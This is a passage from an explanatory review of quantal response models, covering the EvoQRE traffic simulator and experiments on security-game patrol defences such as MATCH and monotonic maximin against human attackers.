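| Patterns learned from recorded traffic, without game theory | 2.87 | 1.9% |
| Quantal response (EvoQRE) | 2.83 | 1.2% |

EvoQRE gave the recorded actions about 1.5 times as much probability as the equilibrium model did. This is good evidence that equilibrium with perfect rationality describes these drivers poorly. It is much weaker evidence for quantal response, because the simulator without game theory did almost as well as EvoQRE. The gap between them was no larger than the variation between training runs.

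The collision rates are of little use for estimating real risk. If 1.2 per cent is the share of eight-second runs with a collision, the simulated drivers crashed about once every 11 minutes, which is far too often for human drivers, even in busy scenes. The model can therefore match ordinary driving quite well and still be badly wrong about the rare events that matter most for safety.

The fitted precision λ also varied by situation. It was about 9.1 for merging onto a highway and 5.4 for turning left across oncoming traffic, so drivers responded less reliably to payoffs when turning left. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of variation in matrix games.

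Engineers can also create difficult tests by lowering the precision. When Pham and colleagues reduced it from 15 to 2, the share of scenarios in which cars came within three seconds of a collision rose from 8.1 to 34.2 per cent. Such tests help engineers find dangerous situations, but they don't show how often real drivers create them.

The paper also includes a proof about whether training settles at a quantal response equilibrium. The proof does not address whether the resulting traffic is safe, and it seems to contain a mistake. The printed rule for updating a driver's choices raises the odds of the better action at every step, so if the values of the actions stay fixed, those odds grow without limit and the driver ends up with an exact best response instead of a noisy one. The trained drivers in the experiments did end up close to quantal response, so this problem affects the proof more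 than the measured fit.

EvoQRE has the best statistical validation of the three traffic models because it was compared with a large set of recorded human driving. But those drivers were not responding to the controller that an engineer would want to test. Pham and colleagues say that trials with real self-driving cars and human drivers are still needed.

Regulators already use simpler driver models for a different purpose, setting a minimum standard for automated driving. According to Wang and colleagues, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires a car to do at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. One of its two reference models is based on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. That model has been compared with people in the kind of situation where regulators apply it, but it describes only how a driver reacts to danger, not what drivers expect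 of each other.

### Patrols against a human attacker

In a security game, a defender has fewer guards than targets and decides how often to guard each target. The attacker knows these frequencies, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and chooses one target. The defender's strategy is fixed and the attacker responds to it, as in a leader-fixed equilibrium.

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Monotonic Maximin*, give an example with one guard and three targets.

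| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if the attacked target is guarded | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Defender's payoff if it is unguarded | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Attacker's payoff if it is guarded | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Attacker's payoff if it is unguarded | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The standard defence is designed for a perfectly rational attacker. It guards target 1 about 15 per cent of the time, target 2 about 64 per cent and target 3 about 21 per cent. Every target is then worth 1.05 to the attacker on average. The theory assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing target 2, which gives the defender an average of 3.5. The defender can make target 2 strictly the best choice for the attacker by guarding it very slightly less.

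An attacker who responds quantally chooses equally good targets equally often, whatever the precision. The defender's payoff therefore falls from 3.5 to −3.8 when the attacker makes even small mistakes, although the defence is optimal against a perfect attacker.

### Experiments with human attackers

Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California tested different defences on people. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games. A defence called COBRA earned significantly higher rewards. It allowed for attackers misjudging how often guards protected each target and choosing targets that were only nearly best. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang and colleagues (2011) found that new defences, including one based on quantal response, did better against human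 participants than the previous leading method.

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues designed the next defence, MATCH, to limit the damage when an attacker makes a mistake, without trying to predict the attacker's choices. For example, if the attacker loses 1 point through the mistake, the defender may lose at most 1 point. MATCH beat the quantal response defence in a comparison using more than 100 payoff tables, even after the researchers had refitted the quantal response model's precision with plenty of data.

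In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) asked whether modelling attackers was worthwhile after all. Their 547 participants played 11,102 games. The main game, inspired by the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport, had eight targets and three guards. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each target, and earned a bonus that depended on their results.

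Nguyen and colleagues kept the noise in quantal response but changed what people respond to. Standard quantal response assumes that attackers calculate each target's expected payoff. In the new model, they give each target a score:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number. A given chance of a guard lowers the score by the same amount whether the reward is large or small. The new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 per cent of 100 other payoff tables, compared with 8 per cent for standard quantal response.

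The researchers then calculated the best patrols against this model and compared them with other defences on 22 sets of payoffs. The table shows how many of these comparisons were statistically significant.

| Attackers | Other defence | New defence better | No significant difference | New defence worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH using the new scores and a tuned limit | 5 | 14 | 3 |
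| Security experts, 8 targets | Perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, with refitted scores | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their choices were closer to perfect rationality than the online workers', with a precision of 0.91 compared with 0.77. The defence built for perfectly rational attackers still did worse on average in all 22 tables, which is strong evidence against using it even with skilled attackers.

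The case for a detailed model over MATCH is weaker. Once MATCH used the same scores and a tuned limit, the two defences performed almost equally well. Even in the first comparison, half of the new defence's 16 average gains were below 0.4 points, in games with payoffs from −10 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues also chose payoff tables in which the defences differed, so the gain in a typical game may be smaller.

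In the game with 24 targets, scores fitted to the game with eight targets still helped, but refitting them with 388 choices from the 24-target game improved the results.

These experiments provide statistical validation in a simplified version of the situation. The attackers were people choosing targets under the defences being compared, which is a stronger test than the traffic studies provided. However, Nguyen and colleagues removed online workers who failed to pick an obviously best target in two check games. This excludes people who weren't paying attention, but may also make attackers look more rational than they are.

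Players also saw the exact chance of a guard at every target, while real attackers have to estimate it by watching. Pita, Yang and colleagues note that the quantal response defence had done best when attackers could observe the defender's strategy perfectly, and question whether it would do as well when attackers see less. They argue that proving a defence optimal is not enough without testing it on people.

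### Evidence from the field

Security agencies have used these games to schedule real patrols. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015) lists police patrols at Los Angeles airport, US Coast Guard patrols at major ports and air marshals on American flights. But *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) says that most of the deployed systems assumed perfectly rational attackers. The use of these systems shows that agencies found the schedules practical, but not that a defence based on a behavioural model would prevent more attacks.

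Terrorist attacks are also too rare to provide much data for fitting a model. Fare evasion and illegal logging could provide more, because offenders make many more choices. Even so, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe question in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* whether there is enough data to build an accurate model in areas such as wildlife protection.

Repeated attacks provide more data, but attackers can also learn from them. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after a success or failure. A poacher who has just lost a snare may avoid that area even if the patrols haven't changed. A model fitted only to attackers' first choices would miss this.

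### A guarantee without a fitted precision

Jiang and colleagues avoid estimating a precision by assuming only that attackers choose a better target at least as often as a worse one, and equally good targets equally often. Every regular quantal response satisfies this condition, as does an attacker who always chooses the best target and splits ties equally. In their defence, **monotonic maximin**, the defender chooses the patrol with the highest payoff against the worst behaviour the condition allows, whereas ordinary maximin allows for any behaviour by the attacker.

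The following table compares the defences in the three-target example. The defender's payoffs follow from the payoff table above.

| Defence | How often it guards targets 1, 2 and 3 | Perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour | Worst attacker who meets the condition | Worst possible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15%, 64%, 21% | 3.5 | −3.8 | −7.5 |
| Monotonic maximin | 37%, 53%, 10% | 1.5 | −3.7 | −8.8 |
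| Maximin | 33%, 20%, 47% | −4.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 |

The worst attacker for a given patrol is easy to find. Jiang and colleagues prove that one of the worst attackers always divides attacks equally among the best few targets, so with eight targets the defender needs to check at most eight cases (the best target, the best two, and so on). Finding the best patrol is harder, because changing the patrol can change the attacker's ranking of the targets, and eight targets have 40,320 possible rankings. They give a method that searches these rankings without listing each one, and a faster method for a weaker condition, which requires only that attackers choose the best target at least as often as any other.

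The guarantee is proved, but it can depend on exact ties. Under the monotonic maximin patrol, targets 2 and 3 are equally attractive, so the condition requires the attacker to choose them equally often. If the attacker values target 3 even slightly more than the model assumes, every attack could go there, and the defender would get −8.8. Moving one percentage point of guarding from target 2 to target 3 makes target 2 better for the attacker by about 0.28 points. This protects against small errors in the payoffs and lowers the guarantee by only 0.03.

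Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations with six targets, three guards and 200 randomly generated payoff tables. When the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, monotonic maximin earned the defender an average of 0.37 against the worst attacker who met the condition. The best logit quantal response defence they tried earned 0.10, the standard defence 0.03 and maximin −0.03. Monotonic maximin was certain to score highest, because it is by definition the best defence against such attackers, so the simulations show only the size of its advantage. They involved no human attackers.

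The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people meet the condition. Suppose one target has a 10 per cent chance of being guarded, a reward of 4 and a penalty of −4, and another has a 40 per cent chance of being guarded, a reward of 10 and the same penalty. The second is worth more to an attacker on average, 4.4 compared with 3.2. But under the scores fitted to online workers, people put so much weight on the chance of a guard that they would choose the first about twice as often as the second, so the guarantee would not cover them.

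A defender could apply monotonic maximin to the fitted scores instead of expected payoffs, because the scores also change linearly with the amount of guarding. The guarantee would then cover people who usually prefer targets with higher scores, however noisy their choices. But the defender would again need data from people to estimate the scores, and the weights Nguyen and colleagues fitted differed between workers and experts and between eight targets and 24.
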